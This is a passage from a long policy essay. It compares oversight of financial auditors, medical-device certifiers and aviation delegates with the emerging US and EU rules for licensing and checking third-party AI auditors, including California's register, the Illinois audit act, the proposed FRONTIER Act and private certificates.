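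The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, all certified to do the same job. If a public body assigned AI evaluators by lottery, the pool for one kind of test might have only two or three evaluators, because they specialise, for example in biology or in deception. The developer could then guess who was coming and would meet the same people repeatedly. Assignment would still be worth having, because it would stop a developer from dropping an evaluator that had criticised it.

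Developers can fairly object to some evaluators on grounds of secrecy, since they would have to open their systems to people they hadn't chosen, who might evaluate a competitor next. But a developer that can reject enough candidates on security grounds can in effect choose its own evaluator. The public body could prevent this by vetting all the evaluators in advance and ruling on any later objection itself.

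Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need a long time to learn a client's business, as they surely do with an AI company. But the factory study gives a reason not to let the same individuals return too often. One answer is to assign an audit organisation for three years and replace part of its team each year, if it has enough staff.

Some people would go further and have just one tester. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 article from an American digital-rights group, mentions proposals for a single testing organisation or a government body that approves AI systems before release. Developers couldn't shop around for a tester, and scarce experts could work together. But nobody else would catch what that tester missed.

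Back-checking a fifth of audits was sensible in Gujarat, where a team could audit up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, a team with 15 plants had only a 3.5% chance of avoiding one all year ($0.8^{15}$). But if six AI developers each have two evaluations a year, and four evaluators share the work equally, each evaluator does three. At the same back-check rate, each has a 51% chance of avoiding one all year ($0.8^3$).

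With so few evaluations, it makes more sense to repeat a small part of every one. A second team could rerun a random selection of the tests if the developer keeps the exact version of the model and gives that team the same access as the first. This would catch invented or careless results. It would be less useful for checking judgements, such as whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

The international ethics code for accountants treats it as a threat to an audit firm's independence when one listed company provides more than 15% of the firm's fees. An AI evaluator that earned all its income in equal shares from six developers would get 16.7% from each, which is above that threshold. Only a firm with plenty of other business, such as Accenture, could easily stay below it.

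A limit on fees would also not make an evaluator like METR more independent, because it depends on AI companies for access, not money. A legal right to that access would probably increase its independence more than any change in who pays.

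## Does an overseer above the auditors work?

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects American financial auditors and has a legal right of access to their files. An audit firm that refuses access can lose the right to audit listed companies.

Before 2002 the large accounting firms reviewed one another instead. Enron, an energy trader that had hidden its debts in off-the-books partnerships, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about \$52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen staff had shredded papers from the audit. A month after the bankruptcy, Andersen announced that Deloitte, a rival, had reviewed its audit practice and given it a clean report. The big firms checked one another in a circle, much like Hurwicz's three guards, and a firm that failed a rival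 could fear an unfriendly review in return.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put an outside inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), above audit firms. Listed companies and stockbrokers fund the PCAOB through compulsory fees, so no audit firm can threaten to cut off its money. The fees came to \$306 million in 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*.

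### What the inspectors read

According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, a firm that audits more than 100 listed companies is inspected every year, and other firms are inspected at least every three years. The inspectors choose which audits to review, partly by risk and partly at random, and the firm has no say. They read the working papers on the hardest parts of each audit and interview the people who did the work. If they think something is missing, the firm can reply in writing. Part I.A of the published report then lists the audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

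PCAOB inspectors have no direct access to the audited company's managers or books, so they often can't tell whether its accounts are wrong. They review the auditor's working papers, whereas the engineering colleges in Gujarat went back to the factory and measured the smoke again. Reviewing the papers works less well if they are false. The PCAOB inspected BF Borgers, an auditor of hundreds of small companies, in 2023. In May 2024 the SEC shut the firm down after finding that its staff had copied old working papers and changed the dates.

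Investors also can't tell whether a deficient audit was one they relied on, because the reports call companies "Issuer A" or "Issuer B". Criticisms of a firm's quality control stay secret permanently if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix them, but it also keeps investors from learning about the weaknesses.

### Do inspected auditors do better work?

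Some governments, including China's until 2022, barred PCAOB inspectors from their territory, even though auditors there worked for companies listed in New York. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors the inspectors could reach with those they couldn't. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. The difference appeared in countries with and without a local audit regulator. Countries that admit American inspectors may differ in other ways from those that refuse them, so the comparison doesn't prove that inspections caused the difference.

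A second study, *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017), is harder to explain away. It looked at companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States. The PCAOB had no authority over their audits, but it could inspect their auditors, who also had American-listed clients. Audits of these companies improved after the auditor's first inspection, and by more than they had under the threat of one. The auditors seem to have changed how they worked in general rather than just tidying the files an inspector might open.

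DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, concluded that inspections work because firms fix the procedures that inspectors criticise. They also noted good reasons to have doubted this beforehand. The inspected audits aren't a random sample, and a stricter auditor costs more and delivers more bad news, so its clients may dismiss it. A shared inspector probably reduces the risk of dismissal, since a client that switches firms will meet the same standards at the next one.

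Investors also seem to have believed companies' profit figures more once inspections began. The inspections started at different times for different companies, depending on their auditor and financial year. In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) found that share prices reacted more strongly to surprising profit figures after inspections had started. Investors can be wrong, as buyers of AAA-rated mortgage securities were, so their belief is weaker evidence than greater accuracy would be. Even so, these studies together make a better case for a second layer of checking than anything in the record of certificate authorities or rating agencies.

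### Better audits or softer inspectors?

In 2024 the inspectors visited 171 firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports that 39% of those audits had a Part I.A deficiency, down from 46% the year before. The table shows the rates at the six largest American firms. Its 2025 figures come from Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

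| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO USA | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The first four firms, known as the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market by value. Their combined rate fell from 20% to 8% in a single year, but the PCAOB, which inspects them, also changed a great deal over that period, so the drop may not mean that their audits improved. The PCAOB changed because it has its own overseer, the SEC, which appoints its members, approves its budget and can overturn its inspection findings.

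In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have abolished the PCAOB within a year and given its work to the SEC, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). In June the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision didn't belong in a budget bill. The ruling meant the provision would need 60 votes in the Senate, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB elimination plan flies into Byrd rule wall in Senate* (2025), and it did not become law.

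The PCAOB survived, but with different leaders and less money. Its chair, Erica Williams, was forced out that July. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 audit-related disciplinary cases in 2025 before she left and five afterwards. The SEC then replaced most of the board and chose a retired Ernst & Young auditor, Demetrios Logothetis, as chair. It also cut the 2026 budget by 9.4% and the chair's pay by 52%. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called the cuts "a crucial check" on the board's considerable authority over audit firms (CFO Brew (2026), in *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed*). He has a point, because an unrestrained inspector can impose a lot of useless work. But the SEC could use the same powers to weaken useful inspections. In November 2026 the board approved an even smaller budget for 2027, \$350 million,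 which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, thinks the new results look suspicious. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he puts the odds against the Big Four's improvement arising by chance at about 14,000 to 1. The PCAOB published a staff study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement, but published none this time. The four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. He suspects that some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings. He adds that the PCAOB's chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work for Ernst & Young, the firm whose rate fell most. He admits that this is speculation, since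 the law keeps the process secret.

The improvement may be real. Ernst & Young credits a \$1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Big Four's rate was only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), so 8% is plausible. Early findings also pointed to an improvement before Logothetis took office. The odds of 14,000 to 1 hold only if the inspectors picked similar audits in both years. The PCAOB's *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* warns that the audits are not a representative sample and that results may not be comparable over time.

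On the other hand, audit firms are challenging inspection findings more often, according to *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings*, a memo from the law firm King & Spalding. The memo predicts that the SEC will view these challenges more favorably. Published deficiency rates alone can't settle the question, because a low rate can result from either lenient inspections or excellent audits.

Logothetis wants inspectors to focus on each firm's system of quality control instead of individual audits. He argues that this would show them whether a firm's governance, culture and monitoring consistently produce good audits. A system can affect thousands of audits that inspectors never open. But DigiNotar's auditors also focused on management systems, and they missed servers without antivirus protection. If inspectors open fewer individual audits, they will have less evidence of whether the system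 works.

### How KPMG learned which audits to fix

PCAOB inspections depend on surprise, but for a while KPMG knew which of its audits the inspectors planned to review. The firm had been doing badly in inspections and hired people from the PCAOB. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) describes how former PCAOB officials revealed the inspectors' plans. KPMG partners then revised the working papers for those audits. Gaetano's *SEC Probe Finds KPMG Auditors Cheating on Training Exams* (2019) reports that PCAOB staff had leaked the confidential documents in exchange for jobs at KPMG.

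This is the same kind of tip-off that ruins Ann's test of Bob, given here in return for a career. It did more harm than cancelling the inspections would have, because anyone who read the results would have taken the repaired audits as typical of KPMG's work. The PCAOB didn't discover the leak itself. KPMG said it heard about the leak from an internal source in early 2017 and then told the regulators.

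KPMG paid a \$50 million penalty in 2019, and in 2022 the PCAOB fined the firm's former head of audit \$100,000 for failing to supervise the staff involved. Inspectors need to know auditing, which most people learn at audit firms, and many inspectors hope to work at those firms later. A one- or two-year ban on joining an inspected firm would make such a bargain less attractive, but it would also make inspectors harder to recruit.

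### Breast implants and a certifier that checked the system

In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies certify most of the riskier medical devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, and a national authority supervises it. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP was secretly filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV announced its visits, so PIP's staff had time to hide the evidence. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested.

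French inspectors exposed the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But they had to act if they had evidence that a device might break the rules, and national law would decide whether they owed patients compensation. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim. In France, a court found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed this in 2015, and the Court of Cassation set the reversal aside in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. TÜV has said throughout that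 PIP deceived it as well.

PIP did deceive TÜV, but a verifier isn't much use if it can't detect a manufacturer's deception. The German authorities above TÜV added little protection, because TÜV could satisfy the rules without looking inside an implant. The EU has since changed the rules so that notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. Teams from other countries now also help assess the notified bodies.

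### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Employees of American aircraft makers approve parts of their companies' designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA told Congress in 2019 that doing all of this work itself would take about 10,000 more people and \$1.8 billion. At Boeing, roughly 1,500 employees had this authority, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff supervised them. The FAA relied on these employees' judgement, while Boeing paid them and decided their promotions.

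Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control program called MCAS, and a fault in a single sensor could make it push the plane's nose down. Boeing made the program much more powerful during development. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people in total. Later in 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS to assess it properly. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements for the plane.

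A House committee's investigation cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated employees who responded said they felt undue pressure. The committee also described cases, on other safety questions, where FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. So the FAA's own oversight was weak too, and more specialists would not have helped much if their managers could set their findings aside.

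Congress tightened the system in 2020. The FAA now has to approve each delegated employee and review the critical parts of a design before it delegates any of the work on them. It had already taken back the final sign-off of each 737 MAX in 2019. Since September 2025, Boeing's staff and the FAA's have alternated weeks signing off some new planes. If both record the faults they find, the FAA can compare its weeks with Boeing's and learn, with little extra work, whether the delegates are as strict as its own inspectors.

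### Accreditors who review each other

Many industries have a tidier arrangement, called accreditation, in which a higher body formally recognises that a verifier is competent and impartial. A typical chain looks like this:

1. A factory pays a certification company to check it against a standard, such as ISO 9001 for quality management.
2. The certification company pays a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or DAkkS in Germany, to assess it.
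3. Assessors from other countries' accreditation bodies review the national one, usually every few years.
4. Bodies that pass sign an international agreement to recognise one another's accreditations, so that a buyer in Japan can accept a certificate from Germany without another check.

The chain therefore ends with accreditation bodies reviewing one another. No world government has to run this system, and foreign reviewers are less exposed to pressure from one country's ministers. EU law also gives each member state a single accreditation body and forbids these bodies to compete, so a certifier can't easily choose a lenient one. But all the bodies benefit when buyers accept the group's certificates, and a reviewer who suspends another country's body may face reviewers from that country at the next review.

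Peer reviewers read procedures, check qualifications and look for conflicts of interest. They also watch an accreditation body's assessors at work on some visits. This can expose an assessor who doesn't understand the subject, but everyone there knows that someone is watching. Reviewers rarely return to a certified factory to repeat the inspection.

In August 2012 RINA, an Italian certifier, gave Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, a certificate for good working conditions. A local firm had inspected the factory for RINA, and an American accreditation body had accredited RINA. About three weeks later, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people. A Pakistani court eventually found that the fire was arson, but barred windows and locked exits had trapped many of the workers. All three organisations had vouched for the factory in some way, but only the local firm's inspectors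 had been in a position to check the exits.

Laboratories are a partial exception. An accredited laboratory that measures lead in drinking water, for example, normally has to take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories and compares their answers. The organiser may know the right answer in advance, as Ann does with her till. No test this simple exists for judging a factory's management, or for most of what an accredited AI auditor would have to judge.

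### When does another layer add anything?

A further layer helps most when its inspectors can see something that the people below them missed or hid. Suppose an auditor's work contains 100 faults, of which 70 are visible in the files and 30 are not. Inspectors who read the files and catch 80% of the visible faults will find 56, leaving 44. A second team reading the files with the same catch rate would find about 11 more, and a third about two. The 30 hidden faults would remain no matter how many teams read the files. But if the second team instead repeated the auditor's work and caught half of the 44 remaining faults, hidden or not, it would find 22.

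The French inspectors who looked at PIP's silicone achieved more than another review of TÜV's procedures could have. PCAOB inspections fall between these two approaches. The inspectors don't repeat the audit, but they choose the files, read the original working papers and can publish what is missing, and the research suggests that this was enough to improve audits. The FAA had the legal power to look more closely at MCAS, but that did little good while its staff depended on what Boeing told them.

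An overseer could also test itself by occasionally having its inspections repeated, like the back-checks in Gujarat. If a team from outside the PCAOB reread a random sample of the Big Four's 2024 and 2025 audit files without knowing the first inspectors' conclusions, it would probably learn whether the auditors had improved or the inspectors had become more lenient.

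## Who will check AI auditors under the new laws and standards?

Under the US state laws passed so far, nobody will inspect AI auditors' files the way the PCAOB inspects those of American accounting firms. California will keep a register of AI auditors and can remove them from it. Illinois lets a company choose its auditor without anyone's approval. A bill in Congress would go further and license the verifiers of the largest developers. The European Union already has a licensing system that covers a small share of AI products.

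| | California (AB 1405) | Illinois (SB 315) | FRONTIER Act (proposed), for the largest developers | EU AI Act (notified bodies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | Anyone who registers | Any competent third party | Organisations with a federal licence | Bodies that a national authority designates |
| What independence means | No interest likely to impair judgement | No financial interest between auditor and developer | Independence from the AI industry | No role in designing the system, no ties to its maker or competitors |
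| Who can remove the auditor | A state agency | Nobody, except the developer | The Commerce Department | The national authority |
| Who sees the report | The company | The company; the state and public get a redacted copy | Government and company together; the public gets a redacted copy | The company; authorities can ask for it |
| What happens if it is wrong | The auditor can lose its registration | No penalty for the auditor | The auditor can lose its licence, but almost nobody can sue it | National courts decide; the body must normally have insurance |

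### California's register and its optional title

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026 (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Under the first (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that day, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only measures whether a model can help someone make a pathogen probably isn't conducting one.

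To register, an auditor only has to supply its contact details, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words, and its working procedures with trade secrets removed. The law requires auditors to use competent staff, but the agency doesn't have to test anyone's competence before registering an auditor.

The independence rules are more demanding. Auditors may not check their own work, assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months, or look for a job at the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final version lets them accept one the day after the audit ends. The longer ban might have been useful, since PCAOB staff once leaked inspection plans to KPMG in exchange for jobs.

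The audit report goes to the company. It must disclose the audit's limitations, such as systems the auditor couldn't see, but the law doesn't require anyone to send it to the state or publish it. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate and remove the auditor after giving it a chance to respond. But an outsider who has never seen the report is unlikely to know it is wrong. Most useful complaints will probably come from the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

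The law gives licensed accountants a separate route. If they follow their profession's own standards, it treats them as meeting its rules on independence and on what a report must contain. The state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This arrangement spares accountants from following two sets of rules, but it leaves much of the checking to people who know more about accounting than about AI.

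The second law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lets auditors apply for the title of "independent verification organization" (IVO). The agency must write the criteria by 1 January 2028. It has to consider an applicant's expertise, staff, conflicts of interest and freedom from the client's control. Clients may pay an IVO at market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result. Grounds for suspending an IVO include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence, but it doesn't have to report the results of its audits.

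Neither law makes an AI company hire an auditor. SB 813 says so expressly.

### Illinois requires the audit but not a licensed auditor

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the act that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 goes significantly further than the laws in California and New York by requiring yearly independent audits. It covers developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Their audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify if that is later.

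The developer picks the auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The act doesn't mention other services the auditor might sell to the same client, as Arthur Andersen did to Enron.

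The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act's section on safety frameworks, which are companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, from risk thresholds to cybersecurity, but the developer decides what to promise on each. If a developer promises to test for biological risks once a year, the auditor can confirm that it did, even if the model changes every month and a yearly test is far too rare. Such an audit is useful for catching a company that broke its promises, but it doesn't establish that the promises were good enough.

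Unlike METR at Anthropic, auditors have a legal right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. But a developer may require them to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An AI auditor who isn't allowed to keep notes will have few working papers of the kind PCAOB inspectors read, so a later inspector would have to start again.

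Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify the redactions. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the act allows the developer to redact it then as well. The officials who enforce the law may therefore depend on the auditor's judgement of passages they can't read.

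A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to \$1 million the first time and \$3 million after that. For the smallest company the act covers, \$1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The act sets no penalty for a careless or dishonest auditor, and the state has no power to disqualify one.

### What a federal licence would add

The FRONTIER Act is a bipartisan bill that would regulate the most capable AI models nationally. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 and pending in committee. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors was pushing in August for committee action in September. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

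The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Those that over three years took in more than \$5 billion and spent at least \$10 billion on AI development would also have to retain an IVO licensed by a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security. The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework and practices were adequate, as well as whether the developer followed them.

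Several details would make this IVO harder to capture than an auditor in Illinois:

- It would send its report to the government and the developer at the same moment, at least every six months. The developer couldn't ask for a softer version before officials had seen the original.
- Officials could read the unredacted report and supporting materials. The Under Secretary could also review a redaction in the public version that seemed too broad.
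- The Under Secretary could order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This could work like the back-checks in Gujarat, although the bill doesn't say that a different IVO must do it.
- The IVO would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend the model.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives an IVO a strong reason to examine models thoroughly, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness to protect itself, which could make the serious ones harder to notice.

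The developer would still choose its IVO and presumably pay it, though the bill leaves rules on funding and conflicts of interest to later regulations. An applicant must show that it is independent of the whole AI industry, which is hard to reconcile with depending on that industry's fees. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent and whether there were enough of them. But nobody would regularly redo the Under Secretary's licensing decisions to check them, and a Commerce Secretary who wanted more lenient oversight could appoint a lenient Under Secretary.

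The bill would also replace much of what the states have done. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois act among the laws the bill targets. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license IVOs, which could lead to a state bill in early 2027.

### The White House accord and the European rules

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 describes four layers of checking, including an outside auditor, but doesn't define that auditor. The companies can so decide what counts as competent or independent, and a firm that checks paperwork might satisfy the accord as well as one that tests models. The six companies now hiring auditors under the accord will set the first precedents, and a company that picks a weak auditor breaks no law.

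The EU's AI Act relies partly on notified bodies, the kind of certifier that missed PIP's fraud. A national authority designates these bodies, monitors them and can suspend or withdraw their designation. The European Commission can investigate a body it has reason to doubt, and can intervene if the national authority doesn't act. Notified bodies must be independent of the maker of the AI system they assess and its competitors, and must normally carry liability insurance.

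Most high-risk AI systems will never be assessed by a notified body. Makers of software for hiring or credit scoring, for instance, assess it themselves. Outside certification is mainly for some biometric systems, such as face recognition that doesn't fully follow the EU's harmonised standards, and for AI in products that already need it, such as medical devices. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

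General-purpose models such as GPT and Claude fall under different rules, in force since August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which asks those with the riskiest models to use qualified independent external evaluators. Nobody licenses these evaluators, and the developer selects them and includes their results in its report on the model to the EU's AI Office.

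The code exempts a developer from using an outside evaluator in two main cases. Either its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The code's example of a proper search is an open call lasting 20 business days. The second exemption allows for the shortage of experts, but a developer may also get no applicants because it offers poor access or a low fee. The AI Office has its own check, because the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

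### What the private certificates mean

Companies that want to reassure customers before these laws take effect can already buy several kinds of certificate or report. Customers could easily mistake one for proof that a model is safe.

*ISO/IEC 42001* is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility and records risks. A companion standard published in 2025, *ISO/IEC 42006*, requires certifiers to have people who understand AI and to spend enough time on each audit. National accreditation bodies can check that certifiers meet these requirements, which makes this the most complete chain of checkers in AI auditing. But the certifiers audit a management system, as DigiNotar's auditors did, so a company could hold a valid certificate and still release a dangerous model.

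*SOC 2* is a report by a licensed accountant on a company's controls over areas such as security and privacy. The fuller version covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The American Institute of CPAs writes the criteria, and accounting firms review one another's work every few years. Customers usually see the report only after signing a confidentiality agreement. They can learn from it whether former employees' access was removed on time, for example, but not whether the company's model helps people make weapons.

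*AIUC-1* applies the same idea to AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. It requires technical tests as well as checks of company policies. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company created the standard and arranges insurance for certified agents. An insurer that pays for failures has more reason to want a strict audit than a certifier that risks only its reputation. But the insurer also earns more when more agents qualify, and a policy large enough to cover a customer-service error would be far too small to cover a catastrophe.

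The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, wrote *AEF-1* to set minimum levels of independence, access and transparency in AI evaluations. Meeting the standard is some evidence that the evaluator was free to do its job, but it doesn't show whether the evaluator chose the right tests.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI assurance levels for comparing audits by how much a reader can conclude from them. The levels range from short audits of particular systems to continuous checks that could withstand deception.

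| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines particular systems for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | The company's claims fit the evidence it showed |
| AAL-2 | Looks at the wider company with more access, and cross-checks more of its statements | The claims hold up unless the company hid something important |
| AAL-3 | Has deep, continuing access and relies much less on the company's word | Serious concealment would probably have come to light |
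| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, even against a company or state determined to deceive | The claims are reliable enough for rivals who don't trust each other |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The upper two levels need methods and institutions that don't fully exist yet.

Suppose a company claims it has trained no model more dangerous than the one it sells. An AAL-1 auditor might examine the public model and find nothing that contradicts the claim. An AAL-2 auditor might also interview staff and compare training records with spending. Neither could rule out a secret training run. The levels are useful because readers can learn of this limit from them before relying on the word "audited".

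Assurance levels such as AAL-2 measure confidence in a company's claim, and the company may have claimed very little. An auditor could be highly confident that a developer follows its safety policy even if that policy is weak. Developers could also treat the level as a target, as happened with AAA credit ratings, and look for the auditor who awards AAL-2 most easily. Neither California nor Illinois requires auditors to state a level, though both require some account of how the auditors did the work.

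### Do the objections hold up?

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, opposed California's SB 813 as premature. Its letter pointed out that AI auditing methods are still developing, and that the bill required no minimum experience, accreditation or independent validation of an IVO's methods. A weak auditor could then appear strong because it held a state title. The group's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which might face audits, and the accounting firm EY, which might sell them.

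The criticism of the missing qualifications is sound, and the final law still leaves the agency to set them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also describes reliable AI evaluation as an unsolved technical problem. But lawmakers who wait for a mature profession could wait indefinitely, because few firms will train auditors without customers. The long lead times in California and Illinois are a reasonable compromise. The FRONTIER Act goes further, since developers would not need an IVO until a year after the first licensed one had room for clients, so the duty would never begin if nobody qualified.

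King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, sees an advantage in licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, because the verifiers can change their methods as models change. Fathom, an advocacy group, wants a competitive market of such verifiers. The record of credit rating agencies suggests that verifiers who depend on the same clients may compete by being lenient. The risk of losing its licence for missing a dangerous model would discourage an IVO from doing this, but only if someone discovers the mistake and the Under Secretary is willing to act.

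Another objection is that certification could shield a company from legal liability, as early drafts of SB 813 would have allowed. At first, certification would have been a defence against lawsuits over harm caused by an AI model. A later draft presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, so a judge or jury can weigh it by its quality and ignore it if it is worthless. The Business Software Alliance feared that companies would now feel forced to buy audits for use in court, but this seems a smaller problem than letting lenient auditors sell legal protection.

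The FRONTIER Act instead protects the verifier. If a model that a licensed IVO assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. They couldn't sue over property damage, however large, even if the IVO had lied deliberately.

One argument for this immunity is that a nonprofit like METR can't insure itself against every possible AI disaster, and the most capable evaluators might refuse the work without it. But immunity also reduces what a dishonest verifier stands to lose. In the earlier example, a false report was worth \$20 million to the verifier. If the verifier could lose only its licence, worth \$100 million in future profits, lying would be profitable unless the chance of exposure was at least 20%. If a court could also take \$300 million, that threshold would fall to 5%. A cap on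 damages for honest mistakes, with no protection for deliberate lies, would keep more of the deterrent and still let small evaluators take part.

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects reputation to help keep auditors in check. It notes that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, as happened to Arthur Andersen. But KPMG remained one of the Big Four after the scandal over the leaked inspection plans. With only a few large auditors to choose from, clients may be unable to abandon a bad one. The coalition also advised legislators on the Illinois and California bills, so it isn't a neutral judge of them.

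People with a stake in the outcome are helping to write most of these rules. SB 813 requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), names Fathom as the source of the bill. Accountants write the SOC 2 criteria, evaluators wrote AEF-1, and in Illinois each developer writes the framework its auditor will judge it against. The heads of Schellman and other audit firms have called for rules on who may audit AI. Their firms would gain business from rules that required more audits or kept out cheaper competitors.

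Such people often know the most, and a standard written without them might be impossible to follow. The danger is greatest when the same group writes the standard, judges compliance and hears complaints. California at least gives the final decision on IVOs to an agency that sells neither AI nor audits. Publishing who proposed and who opposed each requirement would take little effort and would help outsiders spot a rule that mainly protects the people who wrote it.

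Strict independence rules could also exclude the few people who are good at auditing AI. The FRONTIER Act requires auditors to be independent of the AI industry, and regulators could decide that METR is not because of its social ties, and that Transluce is not because of its donors. A large accounting firm with no such ties might get the licence despite knowing far less about deceptive models.

The bill would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules. That would help a generalist firm fill gaps in its knowledge, but several IVOs might then hire the same small biology laboratory and all repeat its mistakes.

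California's rule about former employees looks like a better model because it keeps people from auditing work they were recently involved in but lets them audit other companies. Regulators could treat friendships and donations the same way, barring an evaluator from auditing the company concerned but not from the whole field. They would also have to ask about those ties regularly, because an auditor's friend might join OpenAI after the auditor registers.

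## Can cloud records, secure hardware and cryptography replace trust in people?

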